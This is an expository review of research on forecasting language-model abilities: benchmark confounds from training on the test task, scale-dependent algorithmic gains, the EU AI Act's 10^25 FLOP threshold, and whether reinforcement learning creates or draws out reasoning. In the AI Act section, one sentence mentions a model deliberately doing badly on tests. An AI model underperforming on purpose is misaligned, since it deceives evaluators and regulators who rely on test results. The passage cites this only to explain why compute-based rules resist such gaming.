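A developer can prepare a model for a benchmark without showing it any of the questions. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, call this training on the test task. The developer might add question-and-answer exercises to the pre-training text, or choose text sources by their effect on benchmark scores. Both practices change the relation between compute and score, though neither is cheating.

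The team tested 56 base models with 70 million to 70 billion parameters and compared those trained before and after November 2023, around when developers began to report such practices. They fitted

A = α × max(0, log C − c) + θN + r

where A is accuracy, C is compute, c is the point at which scores leave chance level r, and N is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones. The number of interest is θ, the advantage of a newer model over an older one with the same compute. It was 7 points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K.

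Then they trained every model on the same material, about 100,000 multiple-choice questions for MMLU and 600,000 maths exercises for GSM8K, and tested them all again. The advantage shrank to half a point on both benchmarks and was no longer distinguishable from zero, because the extra training had helped older models a great deal and newer ones little. Compute also became a better predictor. The share of variation the formula explained rose from 94% to 99% on MMLU and from 90% to 96% on GSM8K.

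Two further experiments support this explanation. In the first, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues gave the practice to only some copies of the older models. Those copies scored 9 points higher than the rest on MMLU and 22 points higher on GSM8K, an advantage similar to the newer models'. In the second, they took two tests on which newer models had no advantage and put the same questions in MMLU's format, with lettered options. The newer models then had an advantage. Memorized answers would have helped in both formats, so the newer models had probably learned how to handle multiple-choice questions.

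The same practice also made emergence fade. With more of it, models' scores began to rise at much smaller scales, even on MMLU, where changing the metric does not remove the jump.

Compute predicts a model's performance after standard fine-tuning much better than its performance as released. This is useful to someone who can fine-tune every model before testing it. It is less useful for forecasting what people will be able to do with the next release, because the developer chooses how much of this training to include. The experiment also can't show whether fine-tuning taught the models the test's format or improved their maths. After training on 600,000 worked exercises, an older model may have learned to reason through school problems that it couldn't do before. If so, the newer models' lead on GSM8K was a real difference in ability that the fine-tuning removed.

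### Gains that grow with scale

Better algorithms also change the relationship between compute and performance, and they may not change it equally everywhere. Researchers usually express an improvement as a multiplier, so a method that reaches the same loss with half the compute is a gain of 2 times. An earlier study put the total gain for language models between 2012 and 2023 at about 22,000 times. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to reproduce this estimate by removing the main innovations from a small transformer. Together, those innovations produced a gain of less than 10 times.

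Most of the remaining gain seems to come from methods whose advantage grows with compute. The team compared transformers with the LSTM, the recurrent network that was standard before 2017. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a fairly high loss, and 29 times as much to reach a lower one. Extrapolating to 2017 budgets gives a gap of about 77 times. The gain from replacing Kaplan's advice on model size with Chinchilla's also grows with compute, because the two nearly agree for small models and diverge for large ones. Gundlach and colleagues reconstruct a total gain of 3,360 times at 2023 budgets. The switch to transformers and the switch to Chinchilla's advice together account for 88% of that gain on a logarithmic scale.

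The extrapolation is very long, since the models had at most 29 million parameters, and training a transformer of that size on 20 tokens per parameter takes about 10^17 FLOP. The results also concern loss, not reasoning. But if the pattern holds, a new method that looks worthless in small runs can still raise the scores of large ones. This would complicate forecasts, because scores would rise at high compute but stay the same at low compute. The boundary on MATH Level 5 moved in this way, although that could also be because developers put more post-training into their larger models.

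How much this matters depends on how often researchers re-measure the relationship between compute and performance. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, asks whether AI could improve rapidly through better software alone, and gives an example with invented numbers. Suppose a company trains a model with 10^25 FLOP in 2025 and another with 3 × 10^25 in 2026, and the 2025 methods would have needed 10^26 to match the second model. The new methods then look about 3 times as efficient. But with only the 2025 budget, they might match what the old methods would achieve with 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP, a gain of 2.5 times. The gap between these two estimates is small over one year, but it can be very large if compute grows a thousandfold between measurements.

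### Compute or know-how?

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, tried to measure how much four factors contribute to the differences in MMLU-Pro scores among 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. The factors are compute, progress that all developers share, the know-how of particular developers, and whatever is peculiar to each model. In their formula, ten times the compute multiplies the odds of a right answer by 2.2, which would raise a score of 40% to about 60%.

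Compute explained 32% of the variation in scores across all the models, and 45% among ten major developers. Shared progress explained 3% to 10%, depending on which models were included, and developers' know-how explained 14% to 34% (the introduction gives a narrower range, 14% to 18%). Between 32% and 47% remained unexplained. These unexplained differences are large even within one company. After allowing for compute and date, models at the 90th percentile of efficiency got as much from each FLOP as models at the 10th percentile got from 41 FLOPs. On MATH Level 5 the ratio was 186, so compute is an even weaker predictor of which of a company's models will be good at maths.

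At the frontier, however, Mertens and colleagues attribute most of the performance to compute, with a share of 77% for the best early model (Llama 2 70B) and 88% for the best late one (OpenAI's GPT-4.5). Both findings can hold because compute at the frontier grew by a factor of nearly 5,000 in their data, which outweighs even a 41-fold difference in efficiency. But OpenAI has not published GPT-4.5's compute, so the result depends on an estimate. If the factor of 5,000 refers to these two models, it implies about 4 × 10^27 FLOP for GPT-4.5, which seems high.

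The formula also assumes that an improvement in method multiplies effective compute by the same amount at every scale. If Gundlach and colleagues are right that some gains grow with scale, the regression will attribute part of those gains to compute. The estimates of know-how put Microsoft at 60 times the efficiency of small developers and the Chinese company DeepSeek at only 2.3 times, but the data can't distinguish better training from closer practice for tests like MMLU-Pro.

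I trust the broad pattern more than the percentages. A model trained with a thousand times more compute than another is likely to reason better, but a threefold difference is very weak evidence unless the same developer trained both.

### A legal threshold at 10^25 FLOP

At least one major law relies on this relation. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The developer must then notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce any systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. A developer can argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission can change the threshold or apply the same rules to a model that used less compute.

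The main argument for such a rule is practical. A developer knows roughly how much compute a run will take before it starts, while test scores are available only afterwards and depend on the prompt, the amount of practice and the choice of benchmark. Deliberately doing badly on a test does not change the run's FLOP count. The rule is also supported by Zhang and colleagues' finding that, on most of the benchmarks they studied, more compute raised the limit on what a model could do, and the limit moved slowly. To select models for a closer look, the rule needs only that relation and does not require compute to predict any one model's score.

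The case against using the 10^25 FLOP threshold as a filter is that it misses capable models. Mertens and colleagues estimate that shared progress alone made training 7.5 times as efficient between the first and last periods in their data. By the end of 2024, a developer could therefore get from about 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP what had taken 10^25 in early 2023. The threshold is least reliable for reasoning. Training a 13-billion-parameter model on 13 trillion tokens uses a tenth of the threshold compute, yet the latest boundary for models of that size on MATH Level 5 is 0.94. The threshold can also catch a model that is no better than one it misses. In Son and colleagues' Korean test, DeepSeek-V3, trained with a third of the threshold compute, beat Llama-3.1-405B, trained with more than three times the threshold.

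Whether 10^25 is now too high or too low depends on what the law is for. The Act defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models, which use more compute every year. By that standard, the Commission should raise the threshold, because a fixed one covers more and more models that are far from the frontier. If the concern is a particular dangerous ability, such as planning a cyberattack, the compute needed to reach it falls as methods improve, and the Commission should lower the threshold.

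## Does reinforcement learning create new reasoning abilities or draw out existing ones?

Scaling laws for loss describe base models, but since late 2024 developers have made much of their progress in maths and programming through reinforcement learning (RL). Whether pre-training compute can still be used to forecast these abilities depends on what RL does. RL may only draw out abilities that the base model already has, so that the model does reliably what it used to do once in a hundred tries. A forecaster could then find such an ability by sampling the base model many times, and pre-training compute might predict it. But if RL adds abilities, two base models with the same compute and the same scores could perform very differently after RL, and a curve fitted to base models would not predict the difference.

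### DeepSeek-R1 and the model it came from

The best-documented case is DeepSeek-R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, describe a first version, R1-Zero, that went straight from pre-training to reinforcement learning, with no training on worked solutions in between. The reward depended only on whether the final answer was correct and in the required format. On the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), the share of problems the model solved in one try rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its answers grew steadily longer, and it increasingly checked its work and tried other approaches. At one point in training, it suddenly began to write "wait" much more often, which the team calls an "aha moment".

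The training method, GRPO, matters for the rest of the debate. For each problem, the model writes a group of answers, and the method scores each one against the group:

A = (R − average R) / (standard deviation of R)

R is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. If one of the 16 answers is correct, it gets a score A of about 3.9 and each wrong one gets about −0.26. Training makes the correct answer more probable and the wrong ones less so. If all 16 are wrong, every R equals the average, and the model learns nothing from the problem. A model that solves a problem once in 1,000 tries will produce at least one correct answer in only 1.6% of groups of 16.

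Some of R1-Zero's behaviour was already present before RL. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, gave 500 maths questions to its base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, and found answers containing "Aha", "wait" and "verify the problem". Nearly all the other base models they tested did this too. R1-Zero reflected on its work more often, but its reflections did not necessarily go with higher accuracy. Its answers also grew longer partly because of how GRPO, the RL algorithm, divides the adjustment for each answer by the answer's length. Each token in a wrong answer of 10,000 tokens therefore gets a tenth of the penalty of a token in a wrong answer of 1,000. When the team removed this step and GRPO's division by the standard deviation of the rewards, wrong answers stopped getting steadily longer, and the model reasoned as well as before.

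The prompt can also make RL appear to create more ability than it does. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a base model from Alibaba, averaged 38% on five maths benchmarks when Liu and colleagues gave it only the question, 24% when they added four solved examples, and zero when they used DeepSeek's instructions for R1-Zero. If a developer starts RL with those instructions, part of the gain comes from recovering an ability that the prompt had suppressed.

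Large gains can also take very little compute. Liu and colleagues used RL to raise the same model's score on the 2024 AIME from 16.7%, measured with a suitable prompt, to 43.3% in 27 hours on eight A100 chips. Those chips could perform at most about 2.4 × 10^20 operations in that time, less than a thousandth of the pre-training compute of a Qwen2.5 model this size. The model seems unlikely to have learned much new mathematics in so short a time, though we can't be sure from the amount of compute alone. Guo and colleagues themselves conclude that pre-trained models have substantial potential for complex reasoning, and that hard questions, a reliable checker and enough compute for RL unlock it.

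### Giving the base model more tries

One way to look for a hidden ability is to let the model try many times. If it solves a problem with probability p, the chance of at least one correct answer in N tries is

Pass@N = 1 − (1 − p)^N.

A problem that the model solves once in 1,000 tries adds almost nothing to its one-try score, but the model has a 64% chance of solving it at least once in 1,024 tries. Pass@1 therefore measures average reliability, while Pass@N at large N roughly counts the problems that the model solves more than once per N tries on average. As N grows, the base model should catch up with the trained model if RL only makes existing solutions more likely, but should stay behind if RL adds new ones.

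*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports this test on base models with 7 to 32 billion parameters and versions that other teams had trained with RL. The RL models solved more problems when given one try, but with tens or hundreds of tries, the base models matched and then exceeded them on every maths benchmark. On Minerva, a set of quantitative science problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more of the problems with 128 tries. The results were similar for programming and for maths problems with pictures, although most of the starting models in those tests had already had some post-training. During one training run, Pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while Pass@256 fell.

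Lucky guesses are a serious problem for this test in maths. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses have a 64% chance of including the right one. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind rare successes. Of 25 school maths problems that the base model solved less than 5% of the time, 24 had at least one correct chain of thought. On the AIME, the figure was 5 of 6, excluding one unclear case. Lucky guesses are less of a problem in programming, because a guess will almost never pass all the tests.

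The team also checked whether the base model could have written the RL model's solutions. The base model gave those solutions about as high a probability as its own more typical answers, which suggests that RL selected from solutions the base model could already produce. However, this check covered only two AIME problems. By contrast, a model trained by distillation, in which it imitates solutions written by a stronger model, stayed well above its base model at every N. A gap can therefore persist when training adds something from outside the base model.

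Later work looked inside the models. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) found that RL with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which an automatic check determines the reward, changed the final choice of output but not the model's internal representations of arithmetic errors. *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (2026) likewise reports that internal features hardly change, and argues that models therefore improve most on easy problems. It adds that models can also learn hard problems but forget easy ones in the process, which can hide the gain on subjects with a lot of training.

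A model can learn to solve new problems even if its Pass@N falls. If RL adds ten problems to the set a model can solve and removes fifteen, the total falls by five. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) describes a training method that helps a model keep its ability to solve problems the base model rarely solves. Most of the method's advantage came from keeping that ability, though the evidence covers one model family and two maths benchmarks.

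### Longer training

Yue and colleagues left open whether much more RL would change the result. *ProRL* (Mingjie Liu and others, 2025) reported that it can. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) says that prolonged training in *ProRL* broadened the range of problems the model could solve, mainly on tasks where the starting model had solved few.

Long RL training needs precautions, because the model tends to settle on a narrow set of answers and stop exploring. *Scaling Up RL* (2025), a report from NVIDIA, describes training a model with 1.5 billion parameters for about 16,000 GPU-hours on 136,000 problems. The team skipped problems that the model always or never solved, since these give no signal under GRPO. It also penalized the model for drifting too far from a reference copy, and replaced that copy with a newer one whenever progress stalled. Pass@1 rose by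 14.7% in maths, 13.9% in programming and 54.8% on logic puzzles.

A rise in Pass@1 fits both accounts, so these gains don't settle the question. The starting model had also been trained on DeepSeek-R1's solutions, so it was not a base model, and the training and test puzzles came from the same generators. Still, the largest gain was on the kind of problem that pre-training text is least likely to contain.

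*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) found that during RL, a model began to solve some problems that it had failed in all 256 initial tries, and stopped solving others. Some of the new solutions may be due to chance rather than training. If a model has a 0.2% chance of solving a problem on each try, it has a 60% chance of failing all 256 tries and, with no further training, a 40% chance of solving the problem in the next 256. A second experiment avoids this objection. When the researchers trained only on problems that the model had failed eight times out of eight, total Pass@256 on difficult benchmarks rose above the base model's. What RL adds therefore depends partly on which training problems the developer chooses.

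### Teaching a model to combine skills

Nobody knows exactly which skills a commercial base model met in its training text, so several teams have used artificial tasks in which they control this. Most of these experiments ask whether RL can teach a model to combine skills it already has. (Small networks can learn combinations in ordinary training too, usually after the parts.)

Lifan Yuan and others found in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* (2026) that reinforcement learning (RL) can create new reasoning abilities. *Select and Improve* (2026) found that this depends on what the model has seen before RL. Its problems chain several calculations together, with each result feeding into the next. Training on chains of three to five parts improved the model's performance substantially when it had already seen worked examples of two-part chains. The same RL brought no improvement when the model had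 seen only single calculations, even though it could do every part. Presumably it almost never produced a correct chain that RL could reinforce.

Training a model on separate skills with RL is usually not enough to teach it to combine them. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) compared RL on single operations with RL on tasks that combine them, and found that models trained only on single operations did not learn to put them together. In maths, *OMEGA* (2025) found that models often scored above 69% on each of two skills after RL, but the gains did not reliably carry over to problems that needed both. On problems that required a new approach, accuracy mostly stayed near zero.

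Results in programming were better. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) trained a model to write simulations of bouncing objects. After RL, the model could combine features it had practised separately, which it had almost always failed to do before. Merging two pieces of code may be easier than finding a new step in a proof. The success rate stayed near zero when the simulation needed a new kind of motion, such as a perfectly repeating path. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition* (Park, Kaur and Arora, 2025) studied Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. After RL, models solved puzzles with more numbers than they had trained on, using arrangements of operations they had not seen. They learned balanced expressions such as (a + b) × (c − d) first and remained weak on lopsided ones such as a − (b × (c + d)).

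A model can score higher on longer problems by becoming more reliable on each part, without learning to combine skills. *Composition-RL* (2026) trained models on pairs of linked problems and tested them on chains of three. Accuracy for the 4-billion-parameter model was 69%, compared with 40% for the same model after ordinary RL. An increase in accuracy on each part from 73.8% to 88.5% would produce the same gain, since 0.738^3 is about 0.40 and 0.885^3 is about 0.69.

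Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) ran the most informative of these experiments in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*. They pre-trained models with 100 million parameters on 10 billion tokens of artificial word problems that required 2 to 10 arithmetic operations. They then applied RL at several levels of difficulty and compared the models' Pass@128 scores. They counted a solution only if every step was right, which rules out lucky guesses.

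On problems like those in pre-training, RL raised Pass@1 but never Pass@128, which matches what Yue and colleagues found. On harder problems, RL could also raise Pass@128, by up to 42%. It did so consistently when the training problems took 11 to 14 operations, which the base model could solve occasionally but not reliably. Training on these problems also improved performance on problems with 15 to 20 operations, which the base model almost never solved. This supports the argument in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) that developers can extend a model's range by moving from easier problems to harder ones, so that there is always some success to reward.

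In another experiment, Zhang, Neubig and Yue varied how much of the pre-training text came from a second setting, such as a school instead of a zoo. The model saw only the simplest two-operation problems in that setting. When these made up 0.1% of the text or less, RL failed to carry the model's skills over to the new setting. At 1%, it succeeded even on problems with 20 operations. All of these models had the same number of parameters and training tokens, and so the same training compute. The models are tiny and the problems artificial, but the result shows that training compute does not always predict what RL will achieve.

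### Strategies before and after RL

Cheng and colleagues looked for both effects in larger models. They trained both Qwen3-14B-Base and Google's Gemma-3-12B with RL on 48,000 maths problems, and sampled 1,024 answers to every test question. Gemma had already been through post-training, which may be why it gained less. The table gives scores before and after RL, in per cent.

| Test | Qwen, Pass@1 | Qwen, Pass@1024 | Gemma, Pass@1 | Gemma, Pass@1024 |
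|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 (contest maths) | 73 → 87 | 98 → 97 | 81 → 83 | 95 → 94 |
| AIME 2024 | 16 → 33 | 90 → 83 | 24 → 28 | 80 → 77 |
| AIME 2025 | 12 → 24 | 77 → 83 | 18 → 21 | 67 → 60 |
| CodeContests (programming) | 20 → 26 | 63 → 64 | 23 → 21 | 56 → 55 |
| GPQA (science questions) | 37 → 46 | 100 → 97 | 39 → 39 | 97 → 97 |
| BoxNet (moving boxes to targets) | 4 → 10 | 34 → 51 | 9 → 7 | 16 → 30 |

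In maths, Pass@1 rose in every case and Pass@1024 fell in five cases out of six, but most of the falls are small. Qwen's drop in Pass@1024 on the 2024 AIME comes from two questions out of 30. In 1,024 tries, the base model had solved one of them three times and the other once. Qwen's rise on the 2025 AIME also comes from two questions. Either change could easily be due to chance (p = 0.5). The GPQA column is even less informative at this N, because each question has four options and random guessing would find the right one within 16 tries 99% of the time.

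Guessing is a less plausible explanation for the gains on BoxNet, because a model can't guess a whole plan. Qwen's Pass@1024 rose from 34% to 51%, although its reinforcement learning used only maths problems. Gemma also solved more of the puzzles at least once, even though its one-try score fell. On one puzzle, Gemma's successes in 1,024 tries rose from 0 to 749. Zero successes are still consistent with a true success rate of up to about 0.29%, so the original model may have been able to produce the plan, even if the ability was new to anyone using the model.

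RL can also remove an ability. When Cheng and colleagues added programming problems to Qwen's training, its Pass@1 on CodeContests rose to 32%. But on one problem that the base model had solved in 375 of 1,024 attempts, the new model failed every time because all its programs were too slow.

The effects outside maths were just as uneven. On ACPBench, a test of reasoning about actions and plans, maths training took Qwen from 54% to 66% and Gemma from 69% to 65%. On a test of using software tools, Qwen fell from 31% to 23% while Gemma rose from 43% to 53%. A forecaster who predicted improvement from the maths gains alone would have been wrong about Gemma on ACPBench and about Qwen on the tool test.

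Cheng and colleagues explain these results by treating each answer as a choice of strategy followed by its execution. RL makes the strategies that worked in training more likely, and this preference carries over to problems that the model represents in a similar way. Those problems become easier if they need a favoured strategy and harder if they need a different one. Small changes in how often the model uses a rare strategy can change Pass@1024 without noticeably affecting Pass@1. If the model solves a problem in 0.05% of tries, it has a 40% chance of solving it at least once in 1,024 tries. At a success rate of 0.5%, it is almost certain to do so, while at 0.005% the chance is only 5%.

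To test whether RL changed Qwen's strategies, the team compared 16 answers from before RL with 16 from after it on each of 240 questions, and had another AI model group them by method. The average number of methods per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. On one programming question, the base model used three methods and the RL model used only one of them. But 12.7% of the RL model's answers used a method that appeared in none of the base model's 16 answers to the same question. On a question about finding patterns in text, for example, all 16 base answers compared positions pair by pair, while 11 of the 16 RL answers used a faster binary search.

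That 12.7% doesn't prove that RL created new methods, because 16 answers are too few to show everything a model can do. A method that the base model uses 5% of the time has a 44% chance of being absent from 16 answers. Suppose the base model uses one method 80% of the time and four others 5% each. Its 16 answers would contain an average of 3.24 methods, the same number that Cheng and colleagues observed. If it then wrote 16 more answers without any training, about 9% of them would use a method missing from the first 16. Most of the 12.7% could therefore appear without RL. Binary search is a standard technique that the base model must have seen in pre-training and used on other questions. Cheng and colleagues don't claim that the strategies are new, and they assume in their theory that the set of strategies is fixed from the start.

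### When each account holds

RL mostly draws out existing ability when the problems resemble the pre-training text and the base model already solves them occasionally. These conditions hold for most of the contest maths and programming in the public studies. After RL, Qwen's one-try scores on MATH500, both AIME papers and BoxNet were within 1.3 points of the base model's four-try scores. But that match depends on when training stopped, and Gemma fell 4 to 11 points short of its base model's four-try scores on the same tests. Yue and colleagues found gaps of more than 40 points between RL models' Pass@1 and the base model's Pass@256. For familiar problems, forecasters can therefore sample the base model to estimate a rough ceiling, but not to predict how close RL will bring the model to it.

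RL can add abilities, in any sense that matters to a user, when the model rarely succeeds but has the component skills, and the developer supplies problems just beyond its reach. Suppose a solution takes 20 decisions and the base model makes each one correctly half the time. It will succeed about once in a million tries, so even 1,024 attempts (Pass@1024) will almost certainly all fail. If RL raises each probability to 0.9, the model will succeed about 12% of the time. The base model could already make every decision correctly, but sampling it would almost never produce the complete solution, so this case blurs the line between creating an ability and drawing one out.

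When a model lacks part of an ability, or has never seen the parts combined, RL on the hard problems alone tends to achieve nothing because there is no success to reward. Such a model may need different pre-training text or a stronger model's solutions before RL can help. To forecast an ability that every base model lacks, a forecaster would therefore need to know what text those models were pre-trained on and what problems the developer plans to use for RL, neither of which can be learned from the FLOP count.

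## Can the gains from reinforcement learning be predicted from its compute?

A developer knows its own pre-training text and RL problems, so it can ask the narrower question of how much a particular model will improve if its RL run continues.

### A curve with a ceiling

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, fitted curves of score against RL compute in experiments that took more than 400,000 GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one chip running for an hour). Most of the experiments trained a model with 8 billion parameters on a set of about 53,000 maths problems with checkable answers. The team held back 1,000 of these problems at random and had the model answer each one 16 times after every 100 training steps. The share of correct answers, R, followed an S-shaped curve:

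R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

C is the RL compute so far, measured in GPU-hours, and R₀ is the score before RL. A is the ceiling, the score the model would approach with unlimited RL compute. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half its total gain, and B sets how steeply the score rises. Going from 20% to 80% of the total gain takes 16 times the compute if B is 1, but only about 4 times if B is 1.92, the value for the team's standard recipe.

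Pre-training researchers usually fit a power law. On the longest run here, a power law fitted to the scores between 1,500 and 50,000 GPU-hours gave a ceiling of 100%, but starting the fit at 5,000 GPU-hours lowered it to 74%. The S-shaped curve gave 64.5% both times, and the model's score levelled off near 65%. The two formulas agree once compute C is well above C_mid, so a power law can find the ceiling if it is fitted only to late scores, but those scores are available only after most of the compute has been used.

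The S-shaped curve has a similar problem if the run is short. For example, two models could both start at 20% with B = 1, but one could have a ceiling of 60% and C_mid = 10, and the other a ceiling of 80% and C_mid = 15.

| Compute C | Ceiling 60%, C_mid = 10 | Ceiling 80%, C_mid = 15 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23.6% | 23.8% |
| 3 | 29.2% | 30.0% |
| 10 | 40.0% | 44.0% |
| 30 | 50.0% | 60.0% |
| 100 | 56.4% | 72.2% |

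When C is far below C_mid and B is 1, the gain is close to C × (A − R₀)/C_mid. That ratio is 0.04 for both models, so early scores can be used to estimate the ratio but not the ceiling. At C = 1 the models' scores differ by about 0.1 points, which is less than the standard error of about 1.3 points for a score near 24% on 1,000 questions with one answer each. By C = 100 the gap is 16 points. For this reason, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) avoided the formula in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*. Most of their RL runs were too short to level off, so they fitted a straight line against the logarithm of compute and did not estimate the ceiling.

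### What changes the ceiling and what changes the speed

If a developer compares two training methods only briefly, it may pick the one that improves faster and then stops sooner. Khatri and colleagues therefore compared the fitted ceilings as well as the speeds. These are some of the constants they published:

| Setting | C_mid (GPU-hours) | B | Ceiling A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard recipe, 8 billion parameters | 2,542 | 1.92 | 61.0% |
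| Longer answers (about 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000) | 11,272 | 1.89 | 64.5% |
| Larger batches (2,048 answers per update instead of 768) | 10,909 | 1.70 | 64.5% |
| Larger model (Llama 4 Scout) | 4,242 | 1.65 | 71.0% |

Longer answers and larger batches both raise the performance ceiling, but the model takes more than four times as long to get halfway to it. The larger model, which uses 17 billion of its parameters at a time, outperformed the smaller one with a sixth of the RL compute. Three repeats of the standard recipe gave ceilings within 1.5 points of each other, and the team treats differences under 2 points as noise.

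In the early experiments, the ceiling also depended on numerical precision and the loss function. The programs that generate answers and the programs that train the model compute slightly different probabilities, and calculating the last layer with more precise numbers raised the ceiling from 52% to 61%. DAPO, a popular loss function, ignores a token once its probability has moved too far since the model wrote the answer. CISPO limits the weight of such tokens but still uses them in training, and it had a much higher ceiling.

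Most of the other choices mainly affected speed. They include how to average the loss over answers of different lengths, how to rescale rewards, and whether to drop problems that the model already solves at least 90% of the time. The classification isn't perfectly consistent. For example, the paper's summary lists dropping easy problems as a choice that affects speed, but doing so also led to a higher ceiling in the paper's experiment.

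Whether a choice raises the ceiling or only speeds up training also depends on the rest of the recipe. The team combined the best options into ScaleRL, then undid one choice at a time and trained each version for 16,000 GPU-hours. All the ceilings came out within about 2 points of each other. Even going back to DAPO barely changed the ceiling and only slowed the run (B fell from 2.01 to 1.77). So a developer can't assume that a method that adds nine points to the ceiling in one recipe will do the same in another.

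### How much was left to predict

Khatri and colleagues tested their forecasts by fitting the curve to the first part of a run and then letting the run continue. The later scores closely followed the predicted curves. But the published constants imply that the models had already made most of their gains by the end of the fitted part:

| Run | Fitted up to (GPU-hours) | Share of total gain by then | Tested up to | Share of total gain by then |
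|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard recipe | 8,000 | 90% | 16,000 | 97% |
| Larger batches | 50,000 | 93% | 100,000 | 98% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 16,000 | 90% | 45,000 | 98% |

On the longest run, the curve predicted a rise of at most 3 points over the final 50,000 GPU-hours. This correct prediction is still useful, because a power law would have predicted a much larger rise, and the performance of an unstable run would have fallen. But the test doesn't show that anyone could have estimated the ceiling after 5,000 GPU-hours, when the model had made about a fifth of its gain.

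*Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (2026) fits the same kind of curve to another way of training models with RL. It reports that leaving out the last 30% of the data lowered the fitted ceiling by only 1.6%. Its authors still consider the fits an extra way to compare methods, not a substitute for long runs.

The forecasts also assume that training stays stable. The system cut off answers that became too long, and once it was cutting off 10% to 15% of answers, performance usually fell and did not recover without intervention. The team's starting recipe broke down after about 3,500 GPU-hours, and a recipe based on DeepSeek's became unstable after 6,000. The formula does not allow the score to fall, so a developer has to watch both the curve and signs of trouble, such as the share of answers cut off.

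The 1,000 test problems came from the same collection as the training problems but were held out of training. This is good practice for studying a curve, and pre-training researchers do the same when they measure loss on held-out text, but the results are weaker evidence about performance on other tests. With small batches, scores on outside benchmarks stopped improving early while scores on the held-out problems kept rising, so a forecast based on the held-out problems would have been wrong about the benchmarks. Khatri and colleagues found that the two generally improved together, including on the 2024 AIME, but they leave a full study of the relationship to others.

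### Maths, programming and planning

Cheng and colleagues tested forecasts on outside benchmarks directly. They used two versions of Qwen3-14B-Base, one trained with RL on maths alone and one on maths and programming. They took each version's scores from the first 200 training steps and fitted the S-shaped curve to them, as well as a straight line against the logarithm of compute. They then continued training to step 350, by which point they had used nearly twice as much compute.

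Both formulas fitted the first 200 steps well. On individual benchmarks they explained between 85% and 99% of the variation, so a good fit gave no reason to prefer either one. The constants for the 2024 AIME, after training on maths and programming, show how much the choice matters later. The fitted data end at around 4,000 GPU-hours, and the other rows extend the curves:

| GPU-hours | S-shaped curve | Straight line |
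|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 44% | 45% |
| 8,000 | 46% | 52% |
| 40,000 | 47% | 67% |

This version levelled off in the extra training. The S-shaped curve was closer to its results on the maths tests, the planning test ACPBench and the average score, while the straight line predicted scores that were too high. The version trained only on maths stayed closer to the straight line. A developer who chose a formula based on the first run would have used the wrong one for the second.

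Cheng and colleagues conclude that forecasts are highly reliable up to about twice the compute used to fit them, both for maths and for the average of the five benchmarks. Programming and planning were less predictable. Averaging cancels out some of the ups and downs in the individual scores, so a reliable forecast of the average doesn't mean that a forecast for planning will work. These are the only extrapolation tests here that include planning, and they cover one planning benchmark and one base model.

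The fitted ceilings were unreliable too. For the maths-only version, the ceiling on LiveCodeBench, a programming test, was 100%, the highest value allowed, and C_mid was more than a million GPU-hours. For the other version, the ceiling was 48.5% when the team measured compute in GPU-hours and 38.0% when it counted training steps. That version had already scored 36.7% at step 200, so it appeared to have almost 12 points left to gain by the first measure but just over one by the second. Cheng and colleagues warn that their fitted ceilings don't establish what the models could eventually reach.

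They also offer a reason why both formulas work. In their theory, RL gradually raises the probability that the model chooses a strategy that works, and over a limited range the resulting score stays close to both curves. The proof covers a single training problem and assumes that, after an initial period, only the choice of strategy changes. The theory supports short extrapolations but gives no reason to trust either formula far beyond the data.

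A different score might allow longer forecasts. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) examines RL agents whose average reward does not improve smoothly with compute. Their Elo rating, which measures strength relative to other agents, rose linearly with the logarithm of compute. It could be extrapolated over as much as a hundredfold increase in compute, compared with twofold and threefold in the tests on language models. But an Elo rating doesn't measure what share of problems an agent can solve, so a forecaster would still need a second curve to relate the rating to a useful ability.

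### Does pre-training predict the gains?

All of these curves begin after the developer has chosen a base model. To forecast reasoning from pre-training compute, a forecaster would have to predict the RL curve before the base model exists. Shen and colleagues tried this with chess, where they could train many models and control all of the training data.

Researchers pre-trained models with between 5 million and 1 billion parameters on records of human chess games. They then trained the models to write out possible continuations before choosing a move, and finally used RL on chess puzzles, rewarding a model only if it found every move of the solution. Across 36 combinations of pre-training and RL, the loss after pre-training was a good predictor of how many puzzles a model would solve on its first try after a given amount of RL. Models that had seen more games also improved faster during RL,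 and their rate of improvement grew roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of pre-training tokens.

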